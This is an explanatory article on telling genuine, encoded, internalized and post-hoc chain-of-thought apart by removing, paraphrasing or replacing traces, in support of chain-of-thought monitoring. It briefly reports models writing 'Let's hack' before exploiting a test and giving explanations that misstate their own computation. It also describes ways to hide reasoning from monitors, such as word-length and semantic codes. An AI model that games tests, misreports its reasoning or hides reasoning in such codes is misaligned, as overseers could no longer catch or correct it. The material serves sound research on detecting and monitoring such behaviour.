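# Telling genuine, encoded, internalized and post-hoc chain-of-thought apart by removing, paraphrasing and replacing it

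## What a written chain-of-thought can be

A chain-of-thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Users first got models to write traces by asking them to think step by step, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. A trace is sometimes a record of how the model reached its answer, and it looks like one because it is in ordinary language and writing it usually improves the answer. But the model may also be using a code hidden in the words, working out the answer internally while it writes about something else, or justifying an answer it already had. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by removing the trace, rewording it or replacing it with filler, and checking whether the answer changes.

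### Tokens, forward passes and answer probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It produces each token with one forward pass, a single run through its whole network from the first layer to the last. The pass gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the text back in for the next pass. A trace of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 passes, and the passes after that produce the answer.

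Every pass yields probabilities, so an experimenter can see how likely each answer was as well as which one the model gave. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added a request for the final answer after each trace and read off the probability of each multiple-choice option. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of answer A given question Q and chain-of-thought C is usually written P(A | Q, C). If this probability is 0.98 with the trace and 0.05 without it, the model might still give the right answer in a single try without the trace, but the drop shows how much the answer depended on the trace.

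Writing down intermediate results lets a model work through more dependent steps than its layers allow in a single pass. The layers run one after another, and their number is fixed. Each layer can do a vast amount in parallel, drawing on every earlier token, but a sequence of dependent steps has to fit within the layers available. Later passes can look up internal results from earlier ones, but what a layer computed at one token is available only to higher layers at later tokens. Written tokens avoid this restriction. Once the model has written "340", a result that took all the layers to compute enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can work on it again. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, describes the trace as a form of working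 memory.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) is a theoretical study of transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without a written chain-of-thought, such a model can solve only the narrow class of problems that very shallow logic circuits can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

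A model has room to do a good deal of work without writing it down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on how many elementary operations Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in sequence before the computation has to pass through a readable token. The bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Most of these operations are single multiplications and additions, so thousands of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning.

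The argument also depends on the design of the network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points to "latent-reasoning" architectures, which pass internal vectors from one step to the next instead of tokens or alongside them. In these architectures, information can return to the lower layers without being written as text, so a model could reason at length without writing any of it down.

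### Four ways to arrive at 408

The question 17 × 24, whose answer is 408, is an easy example to follow, although a current model doesn't need a written chain-of-thought to multiply numbers this small.

In genuine reasoning, the model's answer depends on the ordinary meaning of what it wrote. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68", then reads those two numbers and adds them to get 408. If someone changed the 68 to 78 before the model answered, we would expect it to answer 418.

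Now suppose that the model writes "Two such quantities should multiply" and answers 408. The sentence reads as a platitude, but its words have three, four, ten, six and eight letters, and if ten stands for zero they spell out 340 and 68. A model that had learned this convention could recover both partial products and add them. This is encoded reasoning, in which the answer depends on the text through a code that an ordinary reader would miss. The encoded text can also make sense on its own. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where punctuation, spacing or capital letters carry digits or operators, so a trace could read as good arithmetic while the answer depended on something else in the text.

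The model might instead write "Ten days after a Monday is a Thursday" and then answer 408. The words contain nothing that helps with the answer, either plainly or in code, but each token still takes a forward pass. During those passes, the network could compute 17 × 20 at one position and 17 × 4 at another, then add them in a higher layer when it produces the answer. This is internalized reasoning. Any text of similar length might work as well, because the computation doesn't depend on what the text says. Irrelevant text lets the model do more computations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent steps, because no intermediate result is fed back to the lowest layer.

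In post-hoc reasoning, the model already has the answer, 408, before it starts writing. It may have remembered the product, computed it in a single pass, or found it in a hint in the prompt. It then writes "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68", exactly as in the genuine trace. The two cases differ only in whether the model would have reached 408 without the text, so they can't be told apart by reading it.

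Models sometimes produce explanations that do not match their computations. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When given a hinted answer for a cosine it could not easily compute, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it.

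Models can also solve much harder problems without a written trace than they could before. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test had reached about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The minutes measure how hard the problems are for a person, not how long the model took. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that reasoning without a trace improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. So if today's model has to write down its steps to answer a question, its successor may not have to.

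### Load-bearing, faithful and monitorable

Researchers often treat a readable trace as an explanation of the model. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. That claim treats three properties as one, though each needs separate evidence.

A trace is load-bearing if removing or altering it changes the answer. It is faithful, in the definition that Lanham and colleagues adopt, if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It is monitorable if a reader can tell from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a test. Monitorability therefore depends on who is reading the trace and what they want to know. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover everything one can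 learn about a system from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

The model needs the coded sentence about quantities to reach its answer, but the sentence's plain meaning doesn't describe the multiplication. A trace can also be accurate but unnecessary. For example, a model might compute 340 and 68 without writing anything, add them, and only then write both numbers down. This is why Lanham and colleagues warn that post-hoc reasoning is not always unfaithful.

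A plain-language trace can also be necessary for the model to reach its answer, yet omit something that shaped that answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two routes from prompt to answer, one through the trace and one directly past it, and a model can use both at once. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found models doing this on a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, which rules out an answer settled in advance. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a given fact about the patient. If it is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without, then the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers in the first group. The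 share was at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for one clinical attribute. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

An unfaithful trace can still reveal a lot about how a model reached its answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes an experiment in which the evaluation group METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. A second model, which did not see the clues, judged from each trace whether the first had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Its detection rate was still about 99% on clues so simple that the models needed no trace to understand them. In METR's illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims in its trace to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. The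 dream is made up, but a reader can still see how the model got 23.

Sometimes monitoring fails because the reader misjudges the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and the reference solution, but gave the right grade only 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%. Yet the stated reasoning seems to have had some connection to the model's verdicts, since suppressing an internal signal associated with one of the reasoning steps changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. That is modest evidence of faithfulness at best. Still, two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately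 well, so the jury's failure is no reason to call the traces unfaithful.

### Why overseers want to know which kind they have

Korbak and colleagues wrote their position paper because traces offer an unusual chance to catch a model planning something it should not do. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads the trace and flags suspicious cases for blocking or review. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and a monitor that checks only actions may miss that intent.

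The paper gives two reasons to expect this to work. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write down some of its reasoning, for the architectural reasons above, and by default people can understand what it writes because it learned to use words from human text. On easier tasks, it often reasons in writing anyway, out of habit. Habit is the weaker protection because if the model could have planned silently, an innocent-looking trace is poor evidence that it planned nothing. An overseer faces this problem when traces are post-hoc or internalized. When a trace is encoded, the model does have to write its reasoning down, but the monitor doesn't understand what it reads.

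The causes also differ, and developers control some of them. Korbak and colleagues worry that rewarding traces for looking acceptable will make them reflect the model's decisions less well, that penalizing length could lead a model to skip important steps, and that heavy training on correct answers alone could let the language drift away from legible English. They regard even a partial record of the model's thinking as a useful extra layer of safety. They leave open whether the worst harms require hard reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from the institute's tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

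### Mixed traces

A single trace can combine several kinds of reasoning, which makes it harder to diagnose. Asked for 17 × 24, a model could write "17 × 20 = 340", work out 17 × 4 = 68 silently, and answer 408, so part of its reasoning is genuine and part internalized. Liu and colleagues allow for this by defining internalized reasoning as covering part or all of the process, and *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed taxonomy, calls it "partial verbalization". In a medical example from Bürger and colleagues, a model must convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but then takes the patient's age into account within a single forward pass. Deleting the trace would ruin the diagnosis, even though the trace reveals nothing about the part that age played. A trace can also change kind partway through, as when a model needs the first few lines to find the answer and spends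 the rest defending it.

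## What each kind predicts under the three tests

A trace can help a model in three ways. It gives the model more forward passes before the answer, it puts facts and intermediate results on the page in ordinary language, and its exact words or layout can carry a code. Each test takes away a different part of this help:

- In the removal test, the model answers with no trace, so it loses all three.
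- In the substitution test, filler of similar length stands where the trace was. The model keeps the passes but loses the meaning and the wording.
- In the paraphrase test, the model gets a reworded trace. It keeps the passes and the meaning but loses the original wording.

A test "hurts" if it makes the model's original answer much less likely, whether or not that answer was right. The tester compares P(A | Q, C) with P(A | Q), P(A | Q, C′) and P(A | Q, F), where C′ is the paraphrased trace and F is the filler.

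### Deriving the table

Take 17 × 24 again, and suppose for the first three cases that the model can't multiply these numbers without a trace.

The genuine trace for 17 × 24 was "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68". Removing it lowers accuracy because the model no longer has the partial products to add. Replacing it with a row of dots gives the model forward passes but not the 340 or the 68, so accuracy also falls unless the model can use those passes to work out the numbers silently. Paraphrasing it as "Twenty seventeens are 340, and four more are 68" keeps both numbers, so the model still answers 408.

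The encoded trace was "Two such quantities should multiply", in which the word lengths spelled out the partial products 340 and 68. Removing the sentence or replacing it with filler dots hurts because the digits are lost. Paraphrasing it as "These numbers call for multiplication" also hurts, because the meaning stays the same but the words now have 5, 7, 4, 3 and 14 letters, so the model can't recover the partial products.

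In internalized reasoning, the model multiplies silently during the forward passes that produce "Ten days after a Monday is a Thursday". Removing the sentence lowers accuracy because it removes those passes. Paraphrasing it as "A Thursday comes ten days after a Monday" or replacing it with a row of dots doesn't, because either provides about as many passes. This can happen in ordinary models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helps some recent models with multi-step questions even though nobody trained them to use it.

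In the post-hoc case, the model had reached 408 before it wrote anything, so removing the chain of thought doesn't hurt. Paraphrase and filler shouldn't hurt either, but Liu and colleagues treat both results as unpredictable. A model that already has an answer still reads the text, and strange filler or a bad paraphrase might disrupt its answer. The two tests would then measure how the model reacts to odd text, which has little to do with where its answer came from.

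| Kind of reasoning | Removal | Paraphrase | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | hurts | does not hurt | hurts |
| Encoded | hurts | hurts | hurts |
| Internalized | hurts | does not hurt | does not hurt |
| Post-hoc | does not hurt | tells little | tells little |

Each row is a signature, a pattern of results across the three tests. Lanham and colleagues had already matched each suspected fault with its own test. Liu and colleagues instead interpreted the three results together and checked the predictions on models they had trained to have each fault.

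### Which test separates which pair

Only the paraphrase test separates genuine from encoded reasoning, and only the filler test separates genuine from internalized reasoning. Either test separates encoded from internalized reasoning. A tester needs the removal test to separate post-hoc reasoning from any of the others.

Internalized and post-hoc traces are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a tester replaces the trace with dots and the model still answers 408. The model may have used the dots as time to multiply, or it may not have needed that time. Paraphrasing the trace doesn't help, because the answer stays the same in both cases. If removing the trace makes the answer less likely, the trace isn't post-hoc, but it could still be genuine, encoded or internalized. Evidence for internalized reasoning therefore requires two results together: the answer is unlikely with no trace, and filler makes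 it likely again. Lanham and colleagues looked for this contrast by starting with zero filler tokens and checking whether accuracy rose as they added more.

Comparing removal with filler can still mislead if the model is used to having some text before its answer. Removing the text might then cause errors even when the model didn't need the reasoning to reach its answer, and filler would fix them by restoring the familiar format, so a post-hoc trace would look internalized. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, found a similar effect. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, partly because this disrupted the format. Compared with neutral filler, the first half of the original reasoning still moved decisions modestly towards those the model made with all of it. Shortening the filler is a useful check. If a single "..." restores the answer as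 well as 300 dots do, the model probably didn't need the extra passes.

### The order of testing

Removal comes first because its result decides whether the other two are worth running.

1. **Remove the trace.** If the answer survives, stop. The model didn't need the trace for this question, and the usual next step is to find a harder question. If the answer becomes unlikely, go on.
2. **Replace the trace with filler of similar length.** If the answer becomes about as likely as it was with the trace, the result points to internalized reasoning. If it stays unlikely, the model needed something in the text, so go on.
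3. **Paraphrase the trace.** If the answer becomes unlikely, the result points to encoded reasoning, provided that the paraphrase kept every step. If the answer survives, the trace has the genuine signature.

Steps 2 and 3 could be run in either order, but the filler test is easier to run because it doesn't require a second model to reword the reasoning or a check that the meaning is intact.

Three tests with two outcomes each give eight possible patterns. The table accounts for seven, four of them in the post-hoc row. In the eighth, removing and paraphrasing the chain of thought both hurt performance, but replacing it with filler does not. Encoded reasoning is unlikely to produce this pattern, since filler would destroy the code too. A more likely cause is that the paraphrase introduced a mistake. The model could have computed the answer internally when given filler, but it followed the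 mistaken paraphrase when given that instead.

### Other names for the same measures

These tests have several names, and some papers use the same name for different tests. Lanham and colleagues use "filler tokens" for strings of dots up to the length of a full trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the same name for replacing the whole trace with one "...", which effectively removes the trace because it leaves the model almost no extra forward passes. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) has a "Filler Substitution" test that keeps the first steps of a trace and replaces only the later ones.

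| Test | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Removal | necessity or reliance (Liu and colleagues); early answering (Lanham and colleagues); Early Termination (*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*); Filler Tokens, with a single "..." (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*) |
| Paraphrase | paraphrasability (Liu and colleagues); paraphrasing (Lanham and colleagues) |
| Substitution | substantivity or substitutability (Liu and colleagues); filler tokens (Lanham and colleagues); Filler Substitution, for part of a trace (*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) |

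Liu and colleagues' formula gives a negative paraphrasability score when paraphrase hurts, so encoded traces should score negative. Their table of predictions agrees, but they write in one passage that encoded traces should have high scores. Their "substitutability" score is high when filler cannot replace the trace, so "substantivity" is a better name for it.

Papers also differ in how strictly they define "necessity". Liu and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, while Bürger and colleagues apply the 1% cut-off described earlier. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) takes its terms from formal causal analysis. It defines the sufficiency of a set of steps as the probability that supplying them would produce the right answer in cases where another chain had failed. Steps can be sufficient in this sense even if the model could have reached the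 right answer without them.

### What else can look post-hoc

Some silent computation needs no extra tokens. For example, a model might multiply 17 by 24 in the same forward pass that produces the answer, without using its trace. The model didn't have the answer, 408, before it started writing, so the trace wasn't post-hoc in the strict sense, but removing it does no harm. When removal does no harm, a tester can conclude that the model didn't need the trace, but not that it had settled on the answer beforehand.

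An unchanged answer after removal also doesn't show that the model ignored the trace. Removal is a "but-for" test, which checks whether an outcome would have happened without a given cause, and such tests fail when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example of Jim, who dies after being both stabbed and poisoned, when either alone would have killed him. Similarly, a model might read 340 and 68 from its trace when they are there and compute them internally when they aren't.

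Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that models can be influenced by traces they don't need. They gave five fairly small models four kinds of two-choice question and selected 50 correct answers for each pairing of model and task. Replacing the trace with "..." changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairings. They also edited the traces to argue for the opposite answer. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, where traces helped accuracy least, the edited versions changed more than half of every model's answers, so the text clearly affected them. It is less clear whether the models had relied on their original traces, because an argument against a model's answer could change that answer even if the model made no use of arguments in favour.

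### What else can look genuine

No test detects genuine reasoning directly. A trace counts as genuine when removing it lowers performance and the tests show no signs of a code or of silent computation, so traces with faults the tests miss are also classed as genuine. Lanham and colleagues present each of their tests as ruling out one kind of failure, and Liu and colleagues warn that a trace without these faults may still not be perfectly faithful.

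The three tests can miss a code carried by the meaning of the text. For example, a model might learn to mention Paris when it means 340 and Rome when it means 68, and then write "Paris is lovelier than Rome". Removing this sentence or replacing it with filler would hurt performance, but paraphrasing it as "Rome is less lovely than Paris" would not, because the paraphrase still names both cities. The encoded reasoning would therefore produce the same results as genuine chain-of-thought.

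A reader would at least notice that the sentence has nothing to do with multiplication, but other codes of this kind fit their subject. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of code: structural codes use layout, syntactic codes use the choice between equivalent words such as "employment" and "job", and semantic codes use the meaning itself. In one of the paper's semantic codes, a model summarizes loan applications and then decides on each loan from the summary. It presents the education and occupation of English applicants as strengths and those of Welsh applicants as weaknesses, which reveals nationality without naming it. Any paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves the praise or criticism, and therefore the code. The paper also describes the opposite error, in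 which a genuine trace looks encoded because the paraphrase lost a figure the model needed.

The tests can also miss whatever the model takes straight from the question, because they alter only the trace. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, altered each in turn while holding the other fixed. Their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell into three patterns:

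- **Causal chain.** The prompt shapes the trace, and the trace alone determines the answer. On school-level word problems, wrong numbers in the trace cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a wrong answer suggested in the prompt made no significant difference.
- **Common cause.** The prompt shapes both the trace and the answer, but the trace doesn't affect the answer. On long additions, wrong numbers in the trace barely mattered, while a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 78% to 23%.
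- **Full connection.** The prompt and the trace both affect the answer. On multiplication, wrong numbers in the trace cut accuracy from 45% to zero. Yet even when the model had correct working in front of it, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 64% to 49%.

Common cause corresponds to the post-hoc row. A causal chain and a full connection can both produce the genuine signature.

Bürger and colleagues divide necessity into levels because a model can need its trace and still leave an influence out of it, as in their diagnosis task. At level 1, the model needs the trace to reach its answer, which is all that removal can establish. At level 2, it also needs the trace to process the specific fact that a monitor is looking for, such as the patient's age. At level 3, it must devote some minimum number of consecutive forward passes mainly to that fact. They found traces that omitted influences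 at both level 1 and level 2. They expect traces to become monitorable at level 3 if the minimum is large enough, but note that a model could still write about something else during those passes.

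## Choose questions that need written reasoning

On an easy question, every trace looks post-hoc because the model can answer without it. Suppose a model gets 98% of two-digit multiplications right with a trace and 95% without one. Removing the trace lowers accuracy by only three points, whether the model was reading the partial products, decoding them from word lengths or ignoring them. Paraphrasing the trace or replacing it with filler would also have little effect. A tester who used only such questions would mistake a model's traces for post-hoc ones even if the model encodes its reasoning whenever a question is hard enough to need a trace.

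### A selection rule

A workable rule is to keep a question only if the model gets it right in under 20% of attempts without a trace and in over 90% with one. That difference of more than 70 points is large enough to show whether filler raises accuracy as much as the trace does, or whether paraphrasing the trace lowers it again. The 90% threshold matters as much as the 20% one because, if the model often fails even with its own trace, a wrong answer after a paraphrase may be an ordinary mistake.

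The 20% limit is arbitrary. Bürger and colleagues' 1% limit suits the stronger claim that the model almost never has the answer in advance, but it leaves fewer questions to test.

The rule needs a fair number of attempts per question. With ten attempts, "under 20%" means at most one correct answer, and a question on which the model's true accuracy is 40% will pass about 4.6% of the time. With twenty attempts, it will pass about 1.6% of the time. Some questions will still pass by luck, so the tester should measure both accuracies again on fresh attempts and use the new results.

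Multiple-choice questions fit the rule badly because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so it fails the lower limit even when it doesn't know the answer. Questions that call for a number or a name avoid this.

The results hold only for the questions that pass. The same model may write genuine traces for these and post-hoc ones for everything easier.

### What one forward pass can't do

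The selection rule picks out questions that a model fails without a trace, but doesn't explain why the model fails them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain the failure on some tasks by treating a forward pass as a logic circuit. The depth of a circuit is the longest path through its gates from input to output. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce one forward pass, and a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and each gate can read any number of inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* calls a fixed-depth circuit of these gates shallow if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

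The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it:

shallowₙ(d, s) = sup P[C(x, r) = y(x)]

Here x is a random question of length n, y(x) is its right answer, and r is a string of random bits that the circuit C may use. The supremum, or least upper bound, is taken over all circuits with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates. Both d and s have to be fixed before n, because a large enough circuit could store every answer for any single length.

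A task can be too hard for shallow circuits in the worst case and still be useless to a tester. If some shallow circuit fails on only a tiny fraction of inputs, a model could score close to 100% without a reasoning trace. He and colleagues therefore concentrate on tasks where the best average accuracy of any shallow circuit is clearly below 100%. They call a task "maximally serial" if no shallow circuit does better than guessing.

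Their necessity theorem covers any replacement for the trace that ignores what the trace said, such as dots, random tokens or the question written out again. The proof has three steps:

1. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement from the question alone.
2. The model reads the question and the replacement, and answers in one more pass, which is also shallow.
3. Two shallow circuits in a row make another shallow circuit, since their depths add up to a fixed number. The accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling.

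If a model scores 95% with its own trace on a task whose ceiling without written reasoning is 30%, replacing the trace must lower its score by at least 65 points. This holds for every fixed-depth transformer, regardless of training.

The theorem covers 300 dots, even though they take 300 forward passes, because each dot is known in advance. No pass has to wait for a token that an earlier pass chose, so all of them could run at once. The extra parallel work from filler helps some recent models, but it can't lift them above the ceiling.

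A model that scores well above a task's ceiling must therefore get some of its accuracy from what it wrote, so its reasoning can't be purely post-hoc or purely internalized. The theorem doesn't separate genuine from encoded reasoning, because it doesn't assume that a person can read the trace. A model that encoded its partial products in word lengths would also satisfy it.

A second theorem concerns the length of the trace. When a shallow procedure tries to imitate the model's traces, He and colleagues measure its error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the procedure and the model give to any set of traces. This distance is at least as large as the model's lead over the ceiling, so for a model 60 points above the ceiling it is at least 0.6 for every shallow procedure. The tokens in such a model's traces have to build on one another over more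 and more rounds as the questions get longer, so no training can compress the traces to a small, fixed number of tokens. As a rough check, the tester can lengthen the questions. If the traces stay at a few tokens and accuracy holds up, the model isn't using the trace for long serial work at those lengths.

### The A₅ word problem

To test these predictions, He and colleagues needed a task with a known ceiling on accuracy without written reasoning. They used the "word problem" of the mathematical group A₅, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The model gets a list of n rearrangements and has to name the single one that results from doing them in order. It can solve this easily by writing down the running result after each step. Without written reasoning, the ceiling for long lists is essentially the guessing rate, 1 in 60 or 1.67%.

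The A₅ task is hard because the order of the steps matters. Adding up minutes on a clock also has 60 possible answers, but the order of the additions makes no difference, so a shallow circuit can get the answer by counting, which doesn't work for A₅.

Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write the running results reached 100% accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced these traces with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for right answers, still relied on their traces, scoring 71% to 80% with them and under 2% without them.

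The same experiments show why a failure without the trace doesn't prove that the task required one. Models trained with traces also did no better than guessing on the clock task without them, although models trained without traces solved it completely at length 128. The first group could presumably have learned to do the sums without writing them out, but their training didn't require it. They relied on their traces only because of how they had learned the task, and different training could remove the need.

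Models that wrote down only every second running result, or fewer, stayed at the guessing rate, though the theory doesn't require them to fail. A four-layer model trained without traces could follow about 30 rearrangements, so combining two in one pass should be easy. The failure is probably due more to what training found than to a limit on what a transformer can do.

He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning models, a version of the problem in words, about rotating an object with 60 possible orientations. No model scored above 3% without a trace or with filler in its place. With its full trace, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. These questions easily meet the lower limit of the selection rule but fail the upper one.

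### Erasing and shuffling traces in mathematics

Most testers will want more familiar questions. In similar experiments, He and colleagues used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models from DeepSeek. After changing a trace, they made the model answer immediately so that it couldn't start reasoning again.

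Replacing the trace with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. With filler, the models still answered between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, and the largest model scored highest. A random sample from MATH-500 would therefore mix questions that need a trace with many that don't, so questions have to be selected individually.

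Shuffling the sentences of a trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. It would be easy to conclude that the order of the reasoning didn't matter, but by then the model had finished reasoning. A complete trace usually states the answer somewhere, and the model only has to find that sentence. When the researchers kept just the first part of Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME 2024, accuracy stayed close to the share of traces that had already stated the answer:

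| Part of the trace kept | Answer already stated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

A test on a complete trace can therefore end up measuring whether the model copies a stated answer.

Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the trace. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33% on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled traces. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of reordering the tokens. A simpler explanation is that the model can't tell which of the jumbled numbers was the answer. Jumbled text may also disrupt the model in other ways, and this experiment can't separate these effects.

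### Where the theory stops

The theory describes what happens as questions grow without limit. For a network of any given depth, A₅ becomes too hard for one pass at some length, but the theorem doesn't give that length, which a tester needs to choose questions. In the experiments without traces, accuracy collapsed at 16 rearrangements for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models, while eight-layer models still scored 88.6% at 64.

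Extra depth helps so much because a network doesn't have to work through the list one item at a time. It can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 items instead of 127 steps. Doubling the list adds only one round. A large model may therefore be able to solve a problem in one pass even when the problem seems to need many sequential steps.

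A single AIME problem has no useful ceiling on accuracy without written reasoning, since a circuit could store its answer. The ceiling for the whole benchmark is unknown, and the 13% to 33% on MATH-500 is only what four particular models scored.

The result for A₅ also depends on an unproved conjecture that shallow circuits can't solve every problem that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method. He and colleagues have a version that doesn't need the conjecture, but it assumes that the transformer stores its numbers to a fixed precision. Its task is to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

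So the theory is a good reason to try questions with many steps that each depend on the one before. But the tester has to measure whether a given model needs a trace for a given question.

### Does the model follow a wrong step?

Planting an error in the trace can also show how much the model depends on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If they had instead shown the model a complete altered trace and asked for the answer in a new turn, the model could have started again from the question.

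Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 now reads "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 78". The model may carry on with 68 as if nothing had happened, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It may notice the mistake and say so, which is self-correction. Or it may add 78 and answer 418, which is error propagation. They applied this to three models on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The share of altered traces that led to a wrong answer was as follows:

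| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often where it found the questions harder. But there was a confound. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators, while on the other two they had inserted misleading statements, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. They therefore tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on BBH's multistep arithmetic:

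| Gemma's error propagation | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of the same kind still propagated more on the harder task, by a factor of 16 for numerical errors. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

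That split probably overstates the case. In the regression, multistep arithmetic had the highest difficulty level to itself, although misleading statements did less damage there than on BBH as a whole. On that task, the kind of error also made a difference of 46 points. The comparison within MMLU is cleaner, because every subject has the same four-option format and got the same kinds of error. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". Difficulty clearly matters, though an experiment that altered a small model's internal states instead of its text found the opposite trend.

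The "global facts" result also shows that following an error in a trace differs from needing the trace. Those questions test recall more than multi-step reasoning, so the trace probably isn't carrying a long computation. A model that can't reliably recall a fact may accept a confident statement about it. Low accuracy on a benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for the selection rule, because a question can be hard when the model lacks a fact that writing at length won't supply.

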